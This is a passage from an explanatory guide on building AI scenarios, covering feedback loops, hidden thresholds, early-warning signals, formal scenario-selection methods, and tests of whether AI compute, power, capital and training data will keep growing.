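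Measuring only one developer may also miss the threshold, because developers learn from each other. Suppose two developers each retain 0.7 of a gain through their own loop and pick up 0.4 of the other's. Each would be below the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above it.

### The investment loop

A second feedback loop is financial. Revenue pays for compute, compute improves the models, and better models earn more revenue. If each dollar spent on compute brings in more than a dollar of revenue, a developer can keep expanding from its own sales. Otherwise it needs outside money, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

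The two loops can reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Two loops could therefore produce explosive growth together even if each would die out alone. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years.

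Borrowing adds a way for the investment loop to fail. Suppose a developer builds data centres with loans that fall due before it has earned enough revenue to repay them. It then has to borrow again to repay them, and lenders will agree only if they expect the next model to sell well. If they refuse, the developer cancels training runs or sells chips, and the next model disappoints. Revenue then falls short, which seems to justify the refusal. If the lenders had agreed, the same company might have built a better model and repaid them.

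This loop is more like the lake than the research loop is, because both confidence and distrust can sustain themselves. A small rise in interest rates might start a retreat that an equal fall in rates would not reverse, especially if engineers have left and suppliers have cancelled their expansion.

The deciding quantity could be the cash a developer has or can count on over the next year, divided by the payments it must make in that time. Near the threshold, loan terms might shorten, lenders might demand more security, and a growing share of debt might fall due within twelve months. Private companies publish few of these figures, so outsiders may learn about the problem late.

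A failed refinancing need not reduce the compute already in use. A buyer could acquire the data centres cheaply and keep them running, so customers might notice little even as construction of new ones stops. The writer has to decide who ends up with the chips, because this determines whether the failure is a temporary shock or a lasting break.

Rapid technical progress does not guarantee that an AI developer can refinance. According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023. To keep its revenue, a developer must either sell at least five times as much of the same service each year or persuade customers to pay for something better. A writer could therefore combine an amplifying research loop with a failed refinancing, a combination missing from the OECD and British scenario sets.

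### Hidden discontinuities

A hidden discontinuity can arise when several small trends together push a loop across its threshold. Suppose an investment loop has four links and a total strength of 1.2. If chips improve a little more slowly, electricity costs more, customers upgrade less often and lenders charge higher rates, each link might weaken by 7 percent. Each change would be too small to attract much attention, but together they would reduce the loop's strength to 1.2 × 0.93⁴, or about 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1.

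Gradual change in a single condition can have the same effect. As AI takes over more research tasks, *d* might rise from −0.25 to 0.05 over several years, with nothing special happening on the day it passes zero.

A system that later changes abruptly may stay near its old state at first. If the inflow into the clear lake rises from 0.38 to 0.39, the old resting state no longer exists, but the water takes about 25 units of time to become even moderately murky (*x* = 0). By comparison, a small disturbance of the clear lake at zero inflow shrinks by half in about a third of a unit. Anyone who looked for the cause once the water turned murky would probably blame something recent and miss the earlier rise in inflow.

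To write a hidden discontinuity, the scenario writer can privately set the date when the threshold is crossed and tell the story through people who do not notice the crossing. They keep planning for the old path, and their forecasts begin to miss in the same direction. The story should also include the ordinary explanations they give for each miss, such as a bad quarter or a delayed product.

### Early-warning signals and their errors

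Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a bifurcation, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason to expect any warning. In the lake equation, a small disturbance of the clear state halves in 0.35 time units when *a* is 0, in 0.8 when *a* is 0.3 and in 3.7 when *a* is 0.38. Because disturbances last longer, each measurement is closer to the one before, and the measurements vary over a wider range. Analysts can look for both patterns in past data without knowing the equation.

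These signals also produce false alarms. Suppose a method detects 80 percent of approaching transitions and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet periods. If a transition follows 50 of 1,000 periods, the method raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its alarms are right. Analysts often lack the figures for this calculation. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) states that proposed methods "hardly ever characterize their expected error rates". Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, treat false alarms as systematic rather than random.

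The method can also miss a transition. A large shock can push a system into a different state while it is still far from the bifurcation, in which case recovery never slows beforehand. An analyst may also watch the wrong variable. Johannes Lohmann, who studies climate tipping points, warns that only some parts of a complex system take part in a bifurcation, so an arbitrary measurement can produce both misses and false alarms. He therefore argues that the method requires detailed knowledge of the system.

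For automated research, the equivalent test would measure how long a one-off gain or setback affects the pace of progress. Burtsev's equations imply that such effects fade more slowly as the reproduction number approaches 1. But developers release only a few major models a year and keep changing their compute and staff, so collecting enough data might take longer than the transition itself.

The investment loop offers more data, because the prices of traded bonds change daily. An analyst could measure how quickly a developer's borrowing costs return to normal after bad news and whether the recovery takes longer each time. Slower recovery could also reflect a general rise in interest rates or trouble at another company, so it would justify examining the developer's debts but not predicting a failure.

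## How to choose a few scenarios from many combinations

A group that adds a peripheral event and a bifurcation to its usual uncertainties soon has more combinations than it can write up. Four factors with three states each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and ten such factors give 59,049. Groups that draw a 2×2 matrix avoid the problem by keeping only two factors. Formal methods keep more factors and use a stated rule to reduce the combinations. The rule affects whether the remaining scenarios include any breaks in trend, because some rules favour futures in which all the factors fit together.

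### Morphological analysis

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s, and the methodologist Tom Ritchey later adapted it for computers. It has four steps:

1. List the factors that matter and give each a few states that exclude one another.
2. Take every pair of states from different factors and judge whether both could hold in the same future.
3. Delete every combination that contains a rejected pair.
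4. Choose a few of the remaining combinations and write a story for each.

Judging pairs saves work. Four factors with three states each form six pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states, so the group makes 54 judgements instead of examining 81 whole combinations. With ten factors, it makes 405 judgements instead of examining 59,049 combinations.

The invented example below covers AI over the next five years. Average growth in training compute and developers' funding are ordinary uncertainties. Chip supply can include a peripheral event, and the research loop has a threshold above which AI research speeds itself up. The group scores each pair of states from 0 (they contradict each other) to 3 (they fit well together) and rejects any pair that scores 0 or 1. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future technology and the traces of it that distant observers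 might detect, uses the same scale and cut-off. There, a language model supplied arguments for the scores, but people made the final judgements.

| | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows twofold a year | Compute does not grow | Funding is plentiful | Funding is tight | Funding collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply is uninterrupted | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A crisis disrupts it for two years | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
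| The main chipmaker is lost for good | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Research loop stays below the threshold | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Loop crosses it midway | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop is above it from the start | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The group rejects three pairs in these 36 judgements. Suppose it rejects two more in the other 18: fourfold growth with collapsed funding, and no growth with plentiful funding. The five rejections still leave 45 of the 81 combinations, so the group needs another rule to get down to four or five.

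Pairwise judgements also miss contradictions that arise only among three states. Compute could keep doubling each year after a funding collapse if chips became very cheap, or after the loss of the main chipmaker if developers paid its rivals enough. Compute could hardly keep doubling after both events, because chips would be scarce and developers could not pay for them. Yet each pair in this combination is consistent, so it is worth judging some triplets too, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

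Morphological analysis suits a group that has no model and can say which states exclude each other but not how strongly they influence each other. As with the 2×2 matrix, the writer still has to work out the path to each scenario.

### Futures that a consistency filter removes

In 2005, the management researchers Theo Postma and Franz Liebl objected that requiring consistency rules out futures that look paradoxical but could happen. This is a particular problem for breaks, because people judge what fits together by how the world works now, and a break changes how it works.

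Two of the rejected pairs in the example show the danger. Compute could grow almost fourfold a year on average despite a two-year chip crisis, even though the two seem to contradict each other. If it grew eightfold a year after the crisis, as in one version of the earlier Taiwan example, it would reach 576 times its starting level after five years, an average of 3.6-fold a year, which is close to the rate the group ruled out.

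The table also excludes a funding collapse while AI research is speeding itself up, presumably because investors would not abandon a technology improving so fast. But the investment loop can fail while the research loop amplifies. Restoring these two pairs would bring back 12 combinations.

One remedy is to build scenarios up from individual trends. The group draws two or three trends or events at random and must describe a world that contains all of them before anyone may reject the combination. This takes longer than filtering and produces some nonsense, so it works best as a supplement to filtering.

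An easier remedy is to record the reason for every deletion. Ritchey distinguishes logical contradictions from empirical constraints, which depend on what people think is realistic, and from normative constraints, which depend on what they think is acceptable. A group can safely delete a logical contradiction, such as compute that both grows and does not grow. A claim like "Investors would never do that" is empirical, so the group should recheck it before settling on its final set. Written reasons also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the Centre for Future Generations' apparently accidental exclusion of a clear Chinese lead.

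### Cross-impact balances

In a cross-impact balance, experts judge how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others, and not merely whether two states can coexist. The method dates from 2001. Its developer, Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure and its mathematics:

1. Choose the factors and their states.
2. Score the direct effect of each state on every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
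3. Take one combination and add up the scores that each possible state receives from the other factors.
4. Keep the combination if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one it is in.

For a state *l* of factor *j*, the total is

*θ*(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ, *l*)

where the sum runs over all the other factors *i*, *z*ᵢ is the state that factor *i* has in the combination, and *C* is the score for that state's effect on *l*. The combination is consistent if the chosen state of every factor has the highest total, or ties for it.

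Suppose a group considers three factors with two states each: funding is plentiful or scarce, AI progress is fast or slow, and rules for AI are strict or light. Each number in the table scores the effect of the row's state on the column's state. The affected factor's two states get opposite scores, so plentiful funding gives fast progress +2 and slow progress −2.

| | Plentiful funding | Fast progress | Strict rules |
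|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful funding | – | +2 | 0 |
| Scarce funding | – | −2 | 0 |
| Fast progress | +2 | – | +1 |
| Slow progress | −2 | – | −1 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | – |
| Light rules | +1 | +1 | – |

The combination of plentiful funding, fast progress and strict rules is consistent because every factor is in its best-supported state. Plentiful funding gets +2 from fast progress and −1 from strict rules, for a total of +1, so scarce funding has −1. Fast progress also totals +1, with +2 from plentiful funding and −1 from strict rules. Strict rules get +1 from fast progress because it alarms people. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is scarce funding, slow progress and light rules.

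The combination of plentiful funding, fast progress and light rules fails the test because fast progress makes strict rules more likely. Such a world could still exist for several years before the rules tightened. The method therefore selects only self-sustaining states, leaving out the transitions between them.

The result also depends on the scores. Suppose regulators gain the power to stop training runs, so the effect of rules on progress rises from 1 to 3 in both directions. No combination is then consistent. If the group repeatedly moves every factor to its best-supported state and recalculates, the results cycle. Strict rules slow progress, then funding falls and the rules relax. Progress resumes, and funding and strict rules return. Jedlička found this kind of social reaction missing from accounts of gradual catastrophe.

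Cross-impact balances also capture indirect effects, which pairwise consistency checks miss. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances may each support, oppose or be indifferent to a proposal. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. Two of them, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither influences the other directly.

### The application to the IPCC's scenarios

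The IPCC treated the four storylines in its 2000 report as equally possible. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Schweizer and Kriegler tested them with cross-impact balances and found that they varied widely in internal consistency. The set also underrepresented futures in which the world develops by burning a great deal of carbon.

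Schweizer, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, describes an earlier version of the study from her doctoral thesis. Some futures with very high carbon use, whose emissions might have exceeded any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent, and this result held up well when she changed the underlying judgements. A group of scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she assumed global environmental policy had a stronger influence.

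Schweizer interprets the less consistent scenarios as unstable transitions and concludes that the IPCC's scenarios are not equally plausible as long-term trends. That criticism is reasonable for a baseline meant to last a century, but someone looking for breaks in a trend might want to keep an unstable combination and ask what it would turn into.

The missing high-carbon futures continued the world's reliance on fossil fuels, so they were not breaks from past trends either. The gap that cross-impact balances revealed in the set was therefore different from the one the IPCC left by excluding surprises.

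In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel agreed on 15 factors with three states each, which makes more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores for how each state of one factor affects each state of another. Ross and Ross then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, randomly disturbing both the scores and their totals. They acknowledge that these shocks only vary the impacts the panel estimated and do not represent a break in the regime. One model playing five experts may also repeat the same assumptions five times.

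To include a break in a scenario, a writer can score two matrices, one for the world before the break and one for the world after. The second calculation starts from a combination that the first produced. In the small example, the break would be the regulators' new power, and the matrix with the higher scores would be used for the world after it.

Cross-impact balances suit questions where experts know which factors affect which others but have no equations for the effects. They can also be used to check an existing set of scenarios. *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* (Song, Zhang and Lu) applies them to scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality. The scoring takes more work than in morphological analysis because the effect of funding on progress and the effect of progress on funding need separate scores. Four factors with three states each need 108 scores,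 compared with 54 in morphological analysis.

### Scenario discovery

If a group has a computer model and a plan to test, it can let the plan's failures define the scenarios. Robert Lempert, Benjamin Bryant and colleagues at RAND developed this approach, called scenario discovery, in the 2000s. The analyst works as follows:

1. State the plan and what would count as failure.
2. List the uncertain inputs and give each a wide range.
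3. Run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs.
4. Search for a simple set of conditions that separates the failures from the successes. A common search procedure starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, choosing the one that most raises the share of failures in the rest.
5. Write a scenario in which those conditions hold.

Coverage and density measure how well the conditions identify failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that meet the conditions, and density is the failure rate among runs that meet them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and 150 runs meet the conditions, including 120 of the failures. Coverage is 120 ÷ 200 = 60 percent, and density is 120 ÷ 150 = 80 percent, compared with a failure rate of 20 percent across all runs.

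The formula for the delay after a chip crisis can serve as a very small model. Suppose a company can survive a delay of up to one year in its training compute. An analyst runs the formula 1,000 times, with disruptions lasting up to three years. Growth during the disruption ranges from none to the normal fourfold a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 300 runs fail, and the analyst compares three sets of conditions:

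| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption longer than 1 year | 667 | 300 | 100% | 45% |
| Disruption longer than 18 months, growth below twofold | 250 | 237 | 79% | 95% |
| Disruption longer than 2 years, growth below twofold | 167 | 167 | 56% | 100% |

Loose conditions include every failure but also many harmless runs, while strict ones leave out almost half of the failures. The middle row is the best basis for a scenario, and it shows that the company should prepare for a crisis that is both long and severe. The percentages depend on the ranges the analyst chose, so none of them is a probability of failure in the real world.

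The model can produce only the kinds of break written into its equations. This formula includes a crisis, but growth always returns to fourfold a year afterward, so no number of runs would produce permanently slower growth.

*Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) offers a partial answer by dividing the work between people and computers. Its example is an army choosing its vehicles. People first use creative methods to design futures with different structures. The computer then generates many lists of transport tasks within each future and searches for cheap fleets that can carry them out. Abbass and colleagues advise against averaging the results, because each run represents a possible future, not a noisy measurement of a single one. An AI forecaster could similarly write one set of equations in which growth recovers after a crisis and another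 in which it does not, and sample both.

### Choosing for diversity

A set can pass any of these tests and still contain several versions of the same future. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common faults in scenario sets. Conservative sets contain only scenarios close to business as usual, while unbalanced sets add a few arbitrary extremes to the conservative scenarios. To avoid both faults, the paper proposes calculating which scenarios would make the set as diverse as possible.

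A simple measure of diversity is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ. In the four-factor AI example, a set can contain at most three scenarios that differ from one another on every factor. Both sets below contain three such scenarios, and all six passed the consistency filter.

| Set | Compute growth | Chip supply | Research loop | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fourfold | uninterrupted | above threshold from the start | plentiful |
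| A | twofold | two-year crisis | crosses threshold midway | tight |
| A | none | lasting loss | below threshold | collapses |
| B | fourfold | uninterrupted | below threshold | tight |
| B | twofold | lasting loss | above threshold from the start | plentiful |
| B | none | two-year crisis | crosses threshold midway | collapses |

Three such scenarios have to use every state once. They therefore include both the lasting loss of the chipmaker and the self-accelerating research loop, however improbable the group thinks these are. Choosing for diversity is thus a good way to avoid leaving out breaks in trend, if somebody has listed them as factors.

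The two sets have the same count, but a reader can see how they differ. Set A looks like an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic forecast, and many readers would settle on the middle one. Set B raises harder questions, such as how AI research could speed itself up after the world had lost its main chipmaker. A group should therefore compare several equally diverse sets before choosing one.

Adding a fourth scenario to either set introduces no new states, only a new combination of existing ones. Carlsen and Talebian describe this trade-off between covering more possible futures and adding redundant scenarios. The sets they assessed were fairly diverse. In the earlier paper, Carlsen and his co-authors found that a group of existing storylines was not as diverse as it could have been. The two findings are compatible because a set can be fairly diverse without being as diverse as possible.

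Scenarios chosen only for their diversity may make no difference to the decision. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes a way to choose scenarios that expose weaknesses in a plan and also differ from one another. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) searched for good strategies under several scenarios chosen for policy relevance and diversity, and got more robust strategies than a search under a single reference scenario had produced.

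*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) adds plausibility to the criteria and uses a computer to search for sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Any such search needs a definition of plausibility, so Postma and Liebl's objection applies here too.

### Diverse outcomes with a path to each

Most of these methods select end states or input conditions and leave the story to the writer. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, present a program that searches for sequences of events instead. It works in four steps:

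1. The analyst lists the possible actions and, for each, who can take it, what must be true beforehand and what it changes.
2. The analyst names the outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another, the things the reader cares about and the future the reader expects.
3. A script works out the starting situation from news reports and other data.
4. The program finds an acceptable story for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events.

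In an acceptable story, every action serves the actor's aims, responds to another actor, or prepares for an action that does either. The events form one connected chain, change something the reader cares about, and lead to an outcome that differs from the expected one. The program does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried it on possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. They supplied 65 types of action and allowed five events per story. The program returned eight outcomes, which together included wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. Three of those five pairs exchanged strikes or went to war by 1 January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

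Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 1 in 45 chance of including all three. But random picking is a very low standard, because anyone who followed the news could have done much better. The starting data already marked Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States, and Russia as tense with Ukraine. By the time they published the example, Abdelwahed and colleagues also knew which countries had fought, and they present it as an illustration, not a standalone test.

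The stories were less accurate than their outcomes. In the story that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In the story that ends with war only between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first. The program keeps the first acceptable story it finds for each outcome, so an analyst should treat each story as a draft.

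A second trial covered disruptions to four shipping routes. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but attributed it to a blocked canal rather than attacks on ships. It missed the European factory stoppages of January 2024 because the chain leading to a stoppage was more than five events long. For the Panama Canal, it could not show a shipping company moving cargo by rail during a drought because its input did not include a rail link.

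The limit on the number of events matters most when a break from trend depends on several events together. With a limit of seven events instead of five, the war trial produced 11 outcomes, one of which combined the Russia–Ukraine war with a war between Iran and the United States, as happened in June 2025. A search limited to short stories would similarly miss an AI scenario that requires a chip crisis, a failed refinancing and a new law. The analyst should raise the limit until new outcomes become rare or the search takes too long. Polyscene is best suited to questions with a few identifiable actors and a known range of moves.

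## How to test whether compute and data will keep growing

A forecast that "scaling continues" is almost impossible to refute because it doesn't specify what has to grow, how fast or by when. If chip sales slow, the forecaster can point to new data centres, and if construction is delayed, they can point to better software. To make the forecast testable, the forecaster can split it into separate claims about chips, electric power, construction time, capital, human text and the data that AI systems help to generate. Each claim needs a measurement, a date and a value that would refute it.

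Published growth rates differ because they measure different things. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the total capacity of new chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can outpace chip sales for a while if developers give a larger share of their chips to a single run or run it for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of the 3.6-fold annual growth for models since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long and got 1.4 times the speed from each. Runs can't keep getting longer, because the model would be out of date before it was finished. If their length stopped growing, growth in training compute would slow to 2.4-fold a year by the same figures, even without a shortage of chips, power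 or money.

### The largest feasible training run

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated that training runs of up to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. It projected that electric power would become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Two later studies updated parts of this estimate. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American power research institute EPRI, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) again found continued growth feasible. The most credible reasons it gave for a departure from the trend were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

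These studies estimate what is feasible, so a forecaster still has to check what developers do. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The 2030 figure is 400 times as large. If the largest run grew fourfold each year and reached that figure at the end of 2030, it would be about 8×10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 and 3×10²⁷ a year later. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so a run larger than Grok 4's may already have taken place.

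The hardware is easier to observe. Analysts convert different chips into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 data centre to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents that July. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 30 percent of its top speed, it could perform about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the checkpoint at the end of 2027. Under the same assumptions, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 77 million H100 equivalents, almost four times the capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025.

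### Chips

The 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity is already a slowdown from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. A single quarter is a poor test because shipments can change sharply from one quarter to the next. For example, Epoch AI found that the total computing capacity of Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

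In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028, with the number doubling roughly every nine months. The 20 million figure closely matches Epoch AI's count of H100 equivalents sold through 2025. If the count starts at the end of 2025, doubling every nine months would multiply it by sixteen by the end of 2028, while reaching 200 million requires only a tenfold increase. The world could therefore reach 200 million even if growth had slowed below the stated rate, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether the claim is about the target or the trend.

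Analysts disagree about which shortage will come first. Patel argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026) that power in the United States would not be a problem. He expected the main limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Rental prices can help tell a shortage from weak demand. If growth slows while the price of renting a chip rises, buyers want more than suppliers can deliver, but if the price falls, buyers have probably lost interest or run out of money.

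### Power and construction time

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists each site's current and planned power capacity separately. In November 2026, the largest site it tracked was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for the largest site's capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3,600 MW by the time Fairwater has its planned capacity. Unless somebody expands a site or builds one that Epoch AI has missed, the record will grow more slowly than it has since mid-2024.

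That slowdown would not rule out the forecast for 2030. New Carlisle's capacity would have to double only twice in four years to reach 4 GW, but four times to reach 16 GW. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

Individual companies offer clearer tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosures that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If OpenAI has less than 10 GW at the end of that year, the forecast was wrong.

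Construction time could also slow growth, because larger sites tend to take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this argument and gives typical times of one to two years for a cluster of about 100,000 chips and one to three years for a site of more than 1 GW. It gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion site, but Epoch AI now expects it around the start of 2028. Another of its examples, the Abilene site in Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. In November, Abilene had 824 MW for computing hardware, or about 1.15 GW with a typical allowance for cooling and other overheads. So far, these sites haven't taken much longer than planned, although Hyperion is not yet running and could still be delayed.

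Testing a claim about construction time requires defining when construction starts and ends. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing and records when a site first has live power and when it reaches 1 GW. If it cannot observe the first power directly, it assumes the site gets power 150 days after the roof is completed, or later if cooling or electrical equipment is missing.

Epoch AI also forecasts a pause. It expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. "Return to trend" is somewhat generous, because Hyperion should still be about 30 percent below the trend in January 2028. The capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and the fitted line reaches roughly 5 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, when Hyperion should have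 3.7 million.

### Capital: committed, spent and built

Headlines use "investment" for money a company has promised, money it has spent and capacity it can use, so the three are easy to confuse. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of promises by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The four companies other than Oracle spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, Fortune reported that October.

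| | Latest figures |
|---|---|
| Committed | More than $3 trillion by five large cloud companies, and at least $518 billion by Anthropic |
| Spent | About $410 billion by four of the cloud companies in 2025, with plans for up to $740 billion in 2026 |
| Built | AI data centres worldwide drawing 29.6 GW in late 2025 |

Adding up the rows would count some capacity twice, because Google and Amazon spend their own money on data centres that they then rent to Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments include at least $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a draft prospectus that Reuters saw.

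Spending also comes before the capacity it pays for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power. At that price, $740 billion would pay for about 25 GW, nearly as much as all AI data centres drew in late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The companies won't add that much in a year, because they also spend on other things and on sites that will open later.

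Commitments also create risk. Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of its $518 billion in commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, an average of about $41 billion a year over ten years. In 2025, it spent $7.3 billion on computing and earned $4.6 billion. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, so it could probably meet the payments if sales held up. A fall in sales could start the financial retreat described earlier as a failure of the investment loop.

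The cloud companies are also becoming more dependent on lenders. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included an estimate that the capital spending of all five would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. By October, according to The Next Web, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their operations brought in. This is consistent with the estimate, but two companies aren't enough to confirm it for all five.

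Investors grew more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Later in November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

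A fall in share prices doesn't refute the claim that capital will keep growing, because it doesn't by itself cancel any orders. A better test is whether the four largest spenders spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Even if they did, capacity would keep growing. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, so flat spending on chips would still buy about 1.5 times as much new capacity each year as the year before.

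### Human text and what replaces it

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They expected developers to start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

A common rule for balancing model size and data is 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, and with the approximation *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* for compute *C*, parameters *N* and tokens *D*, a run at this limit of 300 trillion tokens would take roughly 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP. On the path to 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, compute would reach that level around the middle of 2029. By the same rule, the largest known run would need only about 41 trillion tokens.

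The shortage could come sooner, since developers discard poor text and often train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests. A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that there is plausibly already too little text for the compute of 2026. Training on good text repeatedly can postpone the shortage. Hobbs and colleagues report that the data used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the stock of text would postpone the shortage by only about nine months.

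Developers have meanwhile put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models further on scored tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift towards this method after one last tenfold increase in ordinary text training, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributed the major recent gains to reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026) reported that the data supplier Scale AI now works mostly on it. Scale AI has an interest in the trend because it sells such data, but its workload is direct evidence of what developers buy.

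A model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so it needs less new human text. Genewein and colleagues think such self-generated data may overcome the text shortage relatively smoothly. But developers still need tasks whose results they can check. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned in 2025 that suitable problems might run short and that gains in mathematics and coding might not carry over to subjects where answers are harder to judge.

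The date when text runs out therefore matters less than it did, and the supply of new tasks matters more. If developers quadruple the compute for reinforcement learning each year but only double the number of tasks, after three years they will be using eight times as much compute per task. Nobody outside the companies can currently measure this well. A developer could find out how much new tasks matter by training two copies of a model with equal compute, one on new tasks and the other on recycled ones.

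### The claim that reasoning compute would slow by 2026

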